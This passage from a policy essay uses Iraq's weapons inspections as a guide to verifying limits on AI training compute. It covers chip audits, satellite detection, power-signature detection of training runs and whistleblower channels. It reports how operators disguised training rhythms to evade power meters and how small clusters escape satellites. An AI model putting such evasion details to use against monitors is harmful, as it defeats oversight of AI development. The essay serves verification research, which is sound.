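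Power readings would not settle the data-centre example, because even in Kimpson and colleagues' best case 5.9% of capacity could escape notice, which is about 106,000 chip-days here. Koopmanschap and Barten list two ways to audit the declared training itself. The verifier can rerun parts of it, or the developer can supply a cryptographic proof that it ran as described. If the operator has to save the data for these checks during training, it cannot easily invent a training run afterwards to fill a gap.

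A declaration's totals can also be correct when one of its entries is false. Between 1991 and 1993, Iraq secretly developed a missile called the J-1 and told inspectors that the work they saw was for a declared missile, the Ababil-100. Iraq later admitted that it had meant to hide the secret project inside the declared one, and staff had removed J-1 parts before inspections. An AI company could similarly report a training run as inference. The total would still be correct, so inspectors could detect the lie only by examining the work itself.

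Inspectors need both balances, because compute accounting misses every chip outside the declared sites and the census misses every misuse inside them. Both also miss hardware that the agreement does not count, such as the gaming chips that Koopmanschap and Barten leave out of their analysis. Both would miss chips from a secret factory too, though Koopmanschap and Barten think no state could secretly build one for frontier chips today. Inspectors have to search physically for chips that are missing from the records.

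### Sales records and an early start

The most useful records came from outside Iraq. UNSCOM called imports the only fixed point in its account of growth media, and it nearly completed its missile accounting because a supplier handed over its data. UNSCOM also asked Iraq's main suppliers about chemical rockets and artillery shells, but they did not provide the information. Iraq had bought many similar conventional munitions from the same companies, so inspectors would have had to sort even complete sales records carefully.

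Far fewer companies supply the AI industry. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and does most of the specialised packaging, and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could check these companies' records against one another. Suppose a chip needs six stacks of memory. If the memory makers report selling 6.6 million stacks for it and the chip's designer reports a million chips, inspectors would need an explanation for the other 600,000 stacks, which are enough for another 100,000 chips.

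Sales records are weakest after the first sale. On paper, Iraq's growth media had gone to the health ministry, and when UNSCOM asked about further orders, Iraq suggested that the inspectors were confusing them with purchases for a forensic laboratory. A smuggler who resells chips through two or three small companies creates similar confusion. The United States and China would also have to accept each other's paperwork or have the right to inspect the companies that produced it. Koopmanschap and Barten do not address how each country would check the other's enforcement.

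Governments can begin counting chips before they have a treaty. Inspectors in Iraq started after a decade of secret production and two wars, when the government already had reasons to lie. Chip makers' shipping records mostly predate any agreement, so few people have had a motive to falsify them to evade one. Manufacturers could preserve those records now at little cost, even if they kept them private until the two governments had agreed on terms.

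An early start would also keep the number of unaccounted-for chips from growing. Koopmanschap and Barten propose tracking each new chip from the factory through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. If that worked, inspectors would have to search only for chips made before the tracking began. If the world's stock of chips doubled every year and all the new ones were recorded, the missing million would fall from 5% of the total to a little over 1% in two years. Those chips would still be enough for ten clusters until they wore out, and better algorithms could make the clusters more useful in the meantime.

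The census would also need a rule for chip disposal from the first day. Owners could be required to keep broken chips until an inspector had recorded the serial numbers and watched the shredding. A chip that someone scrapped without a witness would remain permanently unaccounted for, like the 15,900 munitions that Iraq said it had melted.

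## Searching for what was not declared

A material balance can reveal a missing item only if somebody recorded it. Iraq never reported its largest nuclear plants, and IAEA inspectors visited twice a year before the Gulf War without discovering them. A verifier who checked only declared data centres could miss a hidden cluster of AI chips in the same way.

### What routine inspections missed

Iraq had belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1969, so it had promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and had to let the IAEA check its nuclear material. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) describes routine inspections at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, where inspectors saw two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. These facilities occupied little more than a quarter of the site. Newspapers had speculated for years about secret work, but the IAEA had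 no hard information.

The IAEA's job was to account for the material Iraq had declared, not to look for other buildings. The material was where it should have been, and the agency reported that Iraq had not diverted it. According to New Lines Magazine's *The Disarming of Iraq*, many people took this as an all-clear for the whole country. But elsewhere at Tuwaitha, Iraqi physicists were testing several ways to enrich uranium, which means raising the share of uranium-235, the kind a bomb needs. They also secretly made a few grams of plutonium there.

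By 1991 Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme employed an estimated 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers. Davis and Kay, in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, put the programme's total value at perhaps $5 billion to $10 billion. Both men served on the inspection teams that uncovered it, and they partly defend the IAEA's earlier record. The agency had the power to demand a special inspection of an undeclared place, but no government had asked for one in Iraq or offered evidence to justify it. The agency's directors also had a policy of not working with intelligence services.

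### The search for the magnets

Iraq mainly enriched uranium with a method that the United States had used for its first atomic bomb and then abandoned. A machine called a calutron sends a beam of charged uranium atoms through a strong magnetic field. The field bends the path of the lighter atoms more sharply, so the lighter and heavier atoms land in different places. The process uses a great deal of electricity, and most experts assumed that nobody would go back to it. But Iraq had cheap power to spare and could buy the materials without special licences. Davis and Kay call the oversight a major intelligence error, which independent experts also made.

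The largest plant was at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad. Western analysts had seen the buildings but did not know their purpose, partly because Iraq had left out the visible features that analysts expected of an enrichment plant. During the war, an American aircraft diverted from another mission hit the biggest building with a few rockets. Reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people carrying equipment out, which convinced the coalition that the site was important.

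The first inspectors arrived in May 1991. At Tuwaitha they found that Iraqis had wrecked some buildings further after the bombing and scattered rubble to cover traces of earlier work. Tarmiya was also empty, but its electrical supply remained. Iraq said the site made transformers, but the inspectors noticed that it had far more power than such a factory would need.

Soon after the inspectors left, aerial photographs showed Iraqis digging up large metal discs near Tuwaitha. Analysts realised that the discs were calutron magnets after veterans of the American bomb project studied the inspectors' pictures of Tarmiya and a defector described the programme.

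A second team tried to see the equipment. On 23 June it reached the military camp where the equipment was held, but guards refused to let it in. When they relented three days later, the camp was empty. On 28 June the inspectors went without notice to another camp, at Fallujah, and guards stopped them again. Some of the team climbed a water tower and saw about a hundred trucks leaving through the back. Others drove some 30 kilometres around the camp, caught up with the convoy and photographed it while Iraqis fired shots. Iraq later put together a different convoy, and the inspectors spent two days establishing that it was the wrong one.

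The photographs, and pressure from the Security Council, led Iraq to declare its enrichment work on 7 July. It also admitted to nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported. When the war began, eight calutrons were running at Tarmiya in a hall designed for 70. At full capacity the plant could have produced enough uranium for one or two bombs a year, although Davis and Kay are unsure that Iraq could have got all 70 working.

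Kelley (2023), an American nuclear engineer who was one of the IAEA team's deputy leaders, writes in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that the team would almost certainly not have found the enrichment plants without help. The inspectors started with satellite images and help from American specialists in the old technology the plants used.

### Four days in a car park

Enrichment plants alone did not prove that Iraq was designing a bomb. In September 1991 the IAEA's sixth team, led by David Kay, searched for documents in two Baghdad buildings that American intelligence had identified. About nine in ten team members were American, and many read Arabic, so they could choose quickly among thousands of pages.

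At the first building, Iraqi officials made the inspectors give up what they had taken. The next day the team went to the second building, the headquarters of the weapons project, and refused to hand anything over. Soldiers kept the inspectors in the car park from 24 to 28 September. Television crews gave the team some protection by filming during the day, but they left at night. Kay and his deputy, Robert Gallucci, worried that team members with combat training would fight back if soldiers attacked. According to New Lines Magazine, the two men asked the Iraqis to beat them first if they were going to beat anyone. The Security Council issued an ultimatum, and Iraq let the team go with the documents.

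The inspectors had already smuggled out two progress reports. One described work on a bomb that uses explosives to squeeze a core of nuclear material. Payrolls and staff charts showed how large the project was. In October Iraq admitted that it had researched weapons and had built the Al Atheer site partly for that purpose.

The inspectors were unarmed and could not have forced their way out. They succeeded because they had the right address, recognised the important papers, and were backed by governments willing to threaten Iraq together.

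### How inspectors searched

After 1991 UNSCOM and the IAEA turned these improvised methods into a routine. From September 1991 an American U-2 aircraft flew over Iraq for UNSCOM, photographing places that UNSCOM staff had chosen. UNSCOM could keep these photographs and analyse them itself, whereas American officials showed it their satellite images only briefly. UNSCOM also used helicopters for surveillance at lower altitudes. The photographs helped inspectors find suspicious sites, plan visits and check that activity had not restarted at sites they had already inspected.

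However, a fake can look real from the air. In July 1991 American satellites spotted what seemed to be undeclared missiles at an Iraqi base. Inspectors got there within 48 hours, but the missiles were decoys, as Tucker recounts.

For a surprise visit, the team would study a map of the site and take an indirect route so that its Iraqi escorts could not guess the destination. On arrival the inspectors told workers to stay where they were, and helicopters watched the perimeter. Surprise was harder at distant sites because inspectors needed helicopters to reach them, and Iraq insisted on 15 hours' notice so that its air defences would not shoot the helicopters down. The inspectors would name a large block of airspace instead of one place, but this still gave Iraq a clue about where they were going.

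Chemical tests of Iraq's rivers gave useful evidence that the country was not secretly producing plutonium. Soil samples were much less useful because ordinary soil contains uranium. The IAEA also contaminated several other samples while handling them, which led to false accusations. An AI verifier would have no close equivalent to these tests, because a training run leaves no particles in the soil or water. The nearest substitutes are measurements of electricity use and waste heat.

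Thermal satellite images could also clear a site of suspicion. In 2002, when inspectors could not enter Iraq, informants reported that an underground power station near Mosul had become a nuclear facility. The station was supposed to pump cold water from the bottom of a lake up to a hilltop reservoir. A satellite image showed that the water in the reservoir was much colder than the sunlit surface of the lake, so the station was evidently still pumping.

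Document searches improved too. In early 2003 specialists from France and the United States copied the computers of Baghdad trading companies. They made two copies of each drive and left one with the Iraqis under seal, so that either side could show whether the other had altered a file. The records showed that suspicious orders of metal tubes and magnets were for rockets and loudspeakers. Similar searches of companies that buy AI chips might expose a hidden purchase or clear an innocent one.

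### Empty buildings after 1992

The early surprise visits uncovered a great deal, but after 1992 inspectors repeatedly raided suspected sites and found nothing. Tucker, writing in 1996, blamed Iraqi spying above all. Iraq eavesdropped on the inspectors and placed agents among UNSCOM's staff, so it sometimes knew where they were going. Some sites looked as though somebody had carefully cleaned them just before the team arrived.

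That was probably true of some sites, but most of them must have held little, since Iraq had secretly destroyed its hidden weapons in 1991. Iraq had kept many of its documents, but inspectors did not find them. Iraq itself handed them over in August 1995, at a chicken house outside Baghdad. Inspectors could therefore conclude very little from finding a building empty.

Delay made the results even harder to interpret. In March 1996 Iraq kept a team outside a ministry building for 18 hours. Duelfer later acknowledged that any incriminating papers inside were probably gone by then. Inspectors found an incinerator burning, and Iraq's UN ambassador said that "every building has some kind of smoke coming out". That June Iraq refused to open five military bases, and Ekéus then negotiated the special procedures for sensitive sites.

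Inspectors spent a lot of effort on the most dramatic rumours. According to Kelley, reports that a dam hid nuclear construction led the IAEA to bring in an American dam engineer, who found nothing suspicious. French military divers searched the Tigris for pipes that might cool a secret reactor and found none. In 1998 inspectors visited Saddam's palaces because of persistent stories about weapons factories underneath. Neither they nor the thousands of soldiers who lived in the palaces after 2003 found any.

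Each failed search could prompt a demand for another, since officials could always suggest a place nobody had checked. Tucker thought only "saturation" monitoring, far beyond the UN's means, could force Iraq to move whatever it was hiding. Searching for AI chips would raise the same difficulty, and the chips might be in much smaller buildings.

### How small a cluster can inspectors find?

A data centre turns nearly all the electricity it uses into heat, which it has to remove. Koopmanschap and Barten use this to estimate the size below which satellites can no longer reliably detect one. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling towers or water chillers, which look out of place on a building of only about 2,000 square metres. A 1,000-chip cluster can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container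 with ordinary air conditioning.

The evidence for the 10-megawatt figure is thin. It comes mainly from one program that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed the smaller ones, of which there were only four. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that more effort might detect smaller sites and that intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers.

Whether a small hidden cluster matters depends on the compute threshold. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, which is common in training. At 40% of that speed, 1,000 of them do 4 × 10^17 operations a second and reach 10^24 FLOP in 29 days. The earlier figure of twelve days for this cluster assumed faster 8-bit arithmetic and a better-run job. The next table uses the slower figures to show how long a cluster would take to reach three limits that different proposals have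 set for banned training runs.

| H100s | Power | Satellite detection if nobody hides the site | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Reliable | 7 hours | 3 days | 290 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Mostly reliable | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Weak | 29 days | 290 days | 79 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Very weak | 290 days | 8 years | Centuries |

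To exceed a limit of 10^27 FLOP within a year, a cheat would need about 100,000 chips, and a site of that size would be difficult to hide. The limit of 10^24 that Scher and colleagues propose would require inspectors to find clusters a hundred or even a thousand times smaller. So low a limit may be justified, but it is much harder to enforce by searching, and better algorithms would create pressure to lower it further.

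Electricity records are of limited help in finding hidden clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates that the world has 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Like data centres, cryptocurrency mines and some factories use power steadily day and night. A hidden 0.1-megawatt cluster would use about as much power as a medium-sized business, and there are millions of those.

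Suppose a country has 3,000 buildings that could each plausibly hold 1,000 chips, and inspectors can visit ten buildings a week. (The number of buildings and the rate of visits are invented.) Inspectors would need almost six years to visit them all and would take about three years on average to find a single hidden cluster. The cluster could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in the first month. Even if intelligence reduced the list to 100 buildings, the search would take five weeks on average. Finding the chips could still prevent further runs, but inspectors could not count on stopping the first one.

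### When the owner hides the site

These estimates assume that the owner does not try to hide the cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if the owner does try, nobody can fully rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the larger one would be difficult to hide.

Tarmiya supports their caution. It had a substation of about 175 megawatts, enough to power roughly 175,000 H100-equivalents today. The plant was visible to satellites, but analysts did not understand its purpose. The comparison understates modern detection, because satellites now photograph most places far more often, and because Iraq was running only a few of Tarmiya's machines, whereas a large AI cluster in full use would give off heat all the time. But Iraq exploited analysts' ideas about what an enrichment plant should look like, and a cheat could do the same with data centres.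 A verifier who looked only for large single buildings would do badly if developers learned to spread a training run over many small ones, as Harack and colleagues assume they will.

AI chips would also be easier to move. Iraq needed about a hundred trucks to move its magnets and related equipment. A thousand H100s fit into 125 standard servers, which one or two large trucks could carry. The owner could not remove the heavy power and cooling equipment as quickly. Inspectors who reach an empty building should therefore do what the first team did at Tarmiya and ask whether the building's electrical supply fits the owner's explanation.

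### Recognising training by its rhythm

Power readings are more informative once inspectors know where a data centre is. Kimpson and colleagues' earlier study found that a data centre's total energy use was weak evidence of how much computing it had done. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, October 2026) looks instead at how the power rises and falls from one second to the next.

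In most large training runs, thousands of chips calculate at the same time, then pause to exchange results. Power use is high while they calculate and lower while they exchange results, and the cycle repeats about once a second. Inference has no shared rhythm because users' requests arrive at random. A meter on the building's power supply might therefore distinguish training from inference without revealing the model or the data.

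The rhythm drifts when a chip overheats or a network link slows down, so the researchers borrowed a method from sonar and the search for gravitational waves that follows a faint tone as its pitch changes. They tested it on simulated data centres in which either one big training run or inference took about 90% of the power for computing, while several smaller training jobs ran in the background. They used 200 five-minute simulated recordings of each kind.

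When the operator did not try to hide the training runs, the method detected between 96% and 100% of them, depending on how much the rhythm drifted, with a 1% rate of false alarms. A simpler test that looked for a fixed rhythm found 98% of runs with a steady rhythm but only 23% of those with moderate drift. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, because with only one, the first method's detection rate fell to 33%.

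Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight ways of disguising the rhythm. Most had almost no effect. The best one, an extreme form of irregular scheduling, hid training in 73% of the five-minute recordings. A real run lasts much longer than five minutes, so they combined the evidence from a whole day and set the false-alarm rate at 0.1% for each data centre. They caught 44% of the disguised runs within an hour and 87% within a day. Nearly all of the remaining 13% would have gone undetected no matter how long the meter recorded.

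The disguise also made training less efficient. In a small experiment with a real language model, the operator needed 93% more compute to get an equally good result. At that rate, a 29-day run would take about 56 days on the same chips. Nobody knows whether the increase would be as large for a frontier model, since the test model had only 30 million weights.

A 1% false-alarm rate for each five-minute recording would be useless on its own, because a day has 288 such periods and a compliant data centre would set off about three alarms daily. The stricter test over a whole run raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days of compliant operation. Real data centres might have more false alarms, because some harmless work also has a regular cycle, such as certain scientific programs and inference in large batches. Equipment that smooths a building's power use, which grid operators may want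 for their own reasons, could also hide the cycle unless inspectors put the meter closer to the chips.

All the detection rates come from simulations. The model of training draws on published measurements, but the researchers had to build the model of inference themselves and have not compared it with a working data centre. The method also cannot measure the size of a training run, so it would be most useful at sites declared to run only inference. Because it needs a meter that the verifier owns and the operator cannot tamper with, it can catch an operator who misuses a known data centre but cannot find a hidden one.

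### Why governments do not demand inspections

To look inside an undeclared building, inspectors need the right to a challenge inspection, and somebody has to be willing to use it. Kelley thinks the IAEA has in effect lost its right to special inspections by not using it for about fifty years. He counts two minor exceptions. Romania invited inspectors in 1992 to examine violations it had admitted, and North Korea refused them in 1993.

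Demanding a challenge inspection amounts to a public accusation. The accused government may treat it as an attack on its sovereignty, and the accuser looks foolish if inspectors find nothing. Andersson Sundén and colleagues find that challenge inspections go unused when the violator has a powerful protector. In an agreement between the United States and China, the suspect would itself be a great power. A government that suspected a hidden cluster might keep quiet to protect a trade deal or to avoid revealing how it knew.

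UNSCOM avoided this problem because the Security Council had already accused Iraq, so UNSCOM's staff could choose sites without asking any government to make a new accusation. They depended on the Council's political support when Iraq refused them entry. The Council's unity got the inspectors out of the car park in 1991, but by the late 1990s the Council was divided and Iraq had less to fear from refusing.

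The IAEA sometimes arranges a quiet visit instead, which both sides can describe as voluntary. Kelley was one of two inspectors who went to Syria in 2004 to investigate an American accusation, and they settled the matter without a public dispute. Such a visit is a sensible first step when a government wants to clear its name, but it depends on an invitation, and a guilty government can decide what to show.

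Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a monitoring network that would collect data on electricity grids, chip exports and cloud computing use, as well as voluntary reports from operators. An unusual pattern in the use of compute would automatically trigger an inspection, without anyone having to make an accusation first. States could still request inspections themselves, and the largest data centres would get routine visits. The hardest part is deciding how strong a signal should trigger a visit, and the proposal leaves that open.

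The training rhythm could be one such signal. If 1,000 declared inference sites had suitable meters and the 0.1% false-alarm rate held up in practice, only about one honest site would set off the alarm, and inspectors could easily visit it. Grid data on undeclared buildings would be much less precise. If inspectors watched 5,000 buildings and 1% of them had odd readings each month, they would have to make 50 visits a month, nearly all to innocent owners. If they raised the threshold to reduce that number, a 1-megawatt cluster might never reach it. The host government would probably also control the grid data and could alter it.

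Automatic triggers therefore look most promising at known sites, where inspectors depend least on someone making an accusation. If a government refused a visit, an automatic rule would not get inspectors into the building, but it would still help because the refusal would be a clear breach and the other side would not have to prove its suspicion first.

Each government could make a fixed number of visits a year to undeclared sites without having to justify them. If both sides used all their visits every year, a request would no longer be taken as an insult, and a government could act on a secret tip without revealing it. Ten visits a year would be far too few to search 3,000 buildings at random, so each government would need a good idea of where to look.

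## Using defectors, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies

Inspectors in Iraq could not search every building, so they depended on defectors and foreign intelligence agencies to tell them where to look. These sources supplied some of their best leads and also some badly wrong ones. Proposals for AI agreements rely on similar sources. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with limits on AI research and concludes that whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be the most effective at finding secret projects.

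### Hussein Kamel's defection

Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan in August 1995. Politicians later cited his defection as proof that defectors reveal what inspectors miss, but the order of events complicates that claim.

Iraq's purchases of growth media had already exposed a biological weapons programme, which UNSCOM's experts had judged to be very large, according to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995). Iraq made a partial admission on 1 July, then threatened to stop cooperating unless the Security Council moved towards lifting sanctions by 31 August. On 4 August it gave Ekéus a supposedly complete biological declaration, but still denied having put any agents into weapons.

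Kamel left Baghdad on 7 August. Within a week Iraq had dropped its deadline and invited Ekéus back. It blamed Kamel for everything, claiming he had ordered technicians to hide information without telling the other leaders. On 17 August Iraqi officials admitted that they had filled 166 bombs (a figure they later changed to 157) and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. Over the next two days they admitted that Iraq had built and tested its own missile engines. To hide this, it had exaggerated the number of missiles it had secretly destroyed.

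On 20 August, as Ekéus was finishing his visit, inspectors collected documents from a chicken farm near Baghdad. The nuclear papers alone ran to hundreds of thousands of pages. UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events* describes Kamel as only "ostensibly" the person who hid the documents there. In a report that December (United Nations, 1995), UNSCOM wrote that the documents had helped to verify parts of Iraq's account, and that its work would have taken much longer without Iraq's admissions.

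Ekéus did not meet Kamel until 22 August, on his way back to New York. Iraq had therefore made its main biological and missile admissions before the UN questioned Kamel. Kamel's defection prompted these admissions mainly by making Iraqi officials think their secrets were already out.

| Subject | Known before the defection | What Iraq disclosed afterwards | What Kamel said on 22 August |
|---|---|---|---|
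| Biological weapons | A large programme that had produced agents | Bombs and warheads filled with agents | Iraq had filled them, but nothing remained |
| Missiles | What had happened to most imported missiles | Iraq had made its own engines | No missiles remained, but Iraq had hidden two launchers and its blueprints |
| Nuclear weapons | The main enrichment projects | A crash programme to make a bomb from reactor fuel | There had been no crash programme |
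| Chemical weapons | A programme that included some of the nerve agent VX | Much more VX than it had declared | He had ordered the destruction of all of them |

### Three hours in Amman

The record of the interview, UNSCOM/IAEA's *Note for the File*, shows how hard it was to judge what Kamel knew. He spoke to Ekéus, Maurizio Zifferero of the IAEA and Nikita Smidovich of UNSCOM for about three hours, through an interpreter from the Jordanian royal court.

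Smidovich asked whether Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons and agents, and Kamel replied that "nothing remained". Asia Times' *Selective reading and choice friends* (2003) quotes a later passage in which he said the same of the chemical weapons, missiles and nuclear programme. But he also said that staff had taken documents home, and that Saddam's Special Guards were hiding two launchers in the same place as computer disks about the nuclear programme. Keeping the launchers, he said, was a first step towards producing missiles again.

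Some of Kamel's confirmations were weak evidence because the interviewers had told him the answers. Ekéus started the biological discussion by explaining a diagram of Iraq's programme. When Kamel said that there had been very few biological warheads, Ekéus suggested 25, the number Iraq had given him five days earlier, and Kamel agreed. A defector who wanted to be helpful might also have agreed to a wrong number.

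Kamel also contradicted himself about whether Iraq had destroyed the biological weapons before or after inspections began. He falsely denied the crash nuclear programme. Blix says in an interview, published in Arms Control Today as *Verifying Arms Control Agreements*, that Kamel had been in charge of it. Kamel also claimed that he had decided to disclose everything, although in 1991 he had overruled the scientists who advised doing so.

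Kamel was nevertheless right that the weapons were gone. The inspectors had some reason to believe him, since he had broken with Saddam and wanted foreign support, and the location of a hidden stockpile would have been the most valuable thing he could offer. But he might not have known about weapons that other units had hidden. Iraqi officials also said the weapons had been destroyed, but they could not document it. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Iraq is Still a Threat, U.N. Says*, they claimed to have destroyed everything on oral orders, and one inspector said, "We have to assume the worst." Kamel's testimony should have made the inspectors more confident that the weapons were gone, but it could not have proved it.

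The public heard only part of what Kamel said. Newsweek later reported that the inspectors had kept his account of the destruction quiet, partly so that Saddam would not know how much Kamel had told them. In October 2002 President Bush said the defection had forced Iraq to admit making biological weapons, but he did not mention Kamel's statement that they had been destroyed. Newsweek obtained the interview record and reported that statement shortly before the invasion, as Democracy Now! recounts.

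Kamel had been dead seven years by then. He returned to Iraq in February 1996 after Saddam promised him a pardon, and members of his own clan killed him within days. A cousin of Saddam who had defected with Kamel went into hiding in Europe instead of returning.

### Curveball and the exiles

The Iraqi engineer whom American officials called Curveball invented his information. He arrived in Germany in 1999, applied for asylum and told German intelligence officers that Iraq was making biological weapons in laboratories mounted on trucks. The Germans gave Washington summaries of what he said but mostly kept American officers away from him. The US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) circulated almost a hundred reports from him. In March 2005 a presidential commission led by Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman concluded that the American belief in the mobile laboratories had rested almost entirely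 on him.

Part of his story was easy to check. He had described trucks driving in and out of a building, but satellite images showed a wall across their route. Analysts suggested that the wall might be a temporary structure meant to deceive satellites. UN inspectors visited in February 2003 and found that the wall was permanent. They found nothing to support his account. The CIA withdrew his reports in 2004, and he publicly admitted in 2011 to making the story up.

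Claims about mobile weapons also used up inspectors' time. Blix recalled that when UNMOVIC left Iraq, the questions he most wanted to resolve were about mobile and underground facilities. His staff had been planning random road checks, with inspectors brought in by helicopter. The Iraqi general Amir al-Saadi told Blix that the risk of a traffic accident would have been enough to deter him from moving biological material by road.

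A second source on the mobile laboratories came from the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that wanted to overthrow Saddam. The DIA warned other agencies in May 2002 that the source was a fabricator, but it failed to withdraw his report, and analysts used it again in a major intelligence estimate that October. But the Robb-Silberman commission thought that sources connected with the group had little effect on the overall American assessment, and it found no evidence that the group had coached Curveball.

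Khidir Hamza, a nuclear scientist who had left Iraq in the 1990s, told the US Senate in July 2002 that Iraq could have enough material for three nuclear weapons by 2005. In Amman in 1995, the IAEA's Zifferero had shown Kamel a document connected with Hamza, and both men considered it a fake. Kamel suspected that a foreign intelligence service had produced it, and called Hamza a liar. Kamel was not a neutral witness, but the IAEA had judged the document for itself.

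### Checking intelligence in 2003

Inspectors inside Iraq could test claims that analysts in Washington had no way to settle. In 2001 American agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy up to 60,000 tubes made of a very strong aluminium alloy. The CIA believed they were for centrifuges. Centrifuge specialists at the US Department of Energy thought they were more likely for artillery rockets, because Iraq had already built rockets from tubes of the same alloy and size. Most of the agencies agreed with the CIA.

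Kelley recounts that by 2003 the IAEA had a large standing team for Iraq. Its inspectors examined rocket designs, purchase records and the minutes of Iraqi committees. On 7 March, ElBaradei told the Security Council that the inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq wanted the aluminium tubes for anything except rockets.

In the same speech, thirteen days before the invasion began, ElBaradei dismissed letters about an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger. American officials had held copies since October 2002 but did not give them to the IAEA until February 2003. The agency compared them with genuine letters from Niger's government and concluded, with outside experts, that they were forgeries. Britain maintained that it had other evidence of Iraqi attempts to buy uranium in Africa.

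According to Blix, UNMOVIC inspectors visited many sites that intelligence agencies had suggested but found something at only three, and none of it was related to weapons of mass destruction. One tip led to a stash of documents. The agencies believed that Iraq was hiding its archives in private houses, which would explain the find, but Blix thought that a scientist might simply have taken his work home.

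### How much should a report count?

To judge a source, inspectors should ask how much more likely they would be to receive this report if the programme existed than if it did not. Statisticians call the answer a likelihood ratio. It tells inspectors how far to change their minds:

Odds after the report = odds before × likelihood ratio

The aluminium tubes were weak evidence by this test. A government with a secret centrifuge programme might well order strong tubes, but so would a government that used them to build rockets, so the ratio was not far above 1. Curveball's story was also weaker evidence than its detail suggested, because an asylum seeker had a reason to tell it whether or not the laboratories existed.

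Suppose inspectors think there is a 10% chance (odds of 1 to 9) that a company has a hidden cluster of AI chips. The next table compares three ways of treating people who report such clusters. The percentages in its first two rows are invented.

| | No reward | Reward for any plausible report | Reward only after inspectors confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a report if the cluster exists | 30% | 60% | 55% |
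| Chance of a report if it does not | 2% | 12% | 4% |
| Likelihood ratio | 15 | 5 | About 14 |
| Chance that the cluster exists after a report | 63% | 36% | 60% |
| Chance that it exists if nobody reports | 7% | 5% | 5% |

Paying for every plausible report doubles the chance of hearing about a real cluster but makes each report much less convincing. If ten of a hundred such companies had clusters, inspectors who offered no reward would receive about five reports and find three clusters. If they paid for every plausible report, they would receive about seventeen reports and find six. That might still be worthwhile if inspections were cheap and discreet, but not if every visit caused a diplomatic crisis. Paying only for confirmed reports keeps most of the benefit, and Baker and colleagues suggest this rule for AI whistleblowers.

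Inspectors also have to know whether two reports are independent. If two strangers each send a report with a ratio of 5, the combined ratio is 25, and the chance of a cluster rises from 10% to 74%. If the second report only repeats the first, it would have arrived whether or not the cluster existed, so its ratio is 1 and the chance stays at 36%, where it was after the first report. Almost a hundred reports from Curveball therefore deserved about as much weight as one long interview with him.

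The Niger claim had a similar problem. In 2001 and 2002, a foreign intelligence service had given Washington reports of a uranium deal. When the letters turned up, they seemed to support those reports, but ElBaradei concluded that the reports had been based on the letters.

### Protecting and paying AI whistleblowers

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) provides the best available evidence on why people report wrongdoing. It covers 30 well-known whistleblowers in 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. More than 90% were insiders, and at least 87% seemed to have a moral motive. Money played a part in 27% of cases, although rewards were rarely on offer. Employers or others retaliated against 57% to 67% of the whistleblowers, and four of the 30 received death threats.

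Beri and Baker recommend rewards, legal protection and anonymous channels, which all seem sensible. But they chose their cases from lists of famous whistleblowers, and everyone in the sample had succeeded in reporting something. The sample therefore cannot show how many people knew about similar wrongdoing and kept quiet, or how many false reports an office would receive, and both numbers are needed to estimate a likelihood ratio. Nearly three-quarters of the whistleblowers were in the United States, so the sample is also a poor guide to what a Chinese engineer in a military laboratory would do.

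The US Securities and Exchange Commission is the usual model for rewarding whistleblowers. It gives them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and Scher reports that it has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement between governments might not produce any fines to share, so the parties would need to set money aside in advance, which they might not want to do. Scher and colleagues left payment out of their draft treaty, noting that a government could see rewards as paying its citizens to betray their country.

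Offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families would protect them, but it could also encourage false claims. Kamel's death shows why protection matters, but Curveball, who made up his story, was also seeking asylum. An agency can wait to pay a reward until inspectors have confirmed a report, whereas a person in danger needs protection immediately. Governments could give temporary protection to anyone who proves that they worked at a relevant site, whatever they say about it. Employment is much easier to check than claims about secret training runs, and applicants would have less reason to exaggerate. Permanent asylum could depend on honesty and continuing danger, so that nobody is sent home for an honest mistake.

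A more serious problem is that the draft treaty requires the coalition's technical body both to protect whistleblowers' identities and to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments. An engineer who reported a secret cluster in Shanghai would have to assume that officials in Beijing might soon read the report. Removing the engineer's name would not help much if only a dozen people knew the details. Challenge inspections also need the agreement of the whole executive council, including the United States and China, so the accused government could read the tip and then block the visit. Negotiators would need to exempt whistleblowers' reports from the sharing rule and let a small inspection staff act on them.

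Whistleblowers also need a way to reach the inspectors. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls for channels that can withstand heavy state surveillance. Baker and colleagues doubt that any website or encrypted application would be safe enough for people whose computers might be bugged. They suggest that companies regularly send relevant employees to a nearby office that the verifier has secured. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so nobody watching the door could tell who had reported something. If the 287 people credited on OpenAI's GPT-4 each went for half an hour twice a year, the visits would take only 287 hours a year. Companies with a hundred thousand employees would have to send only some of them.

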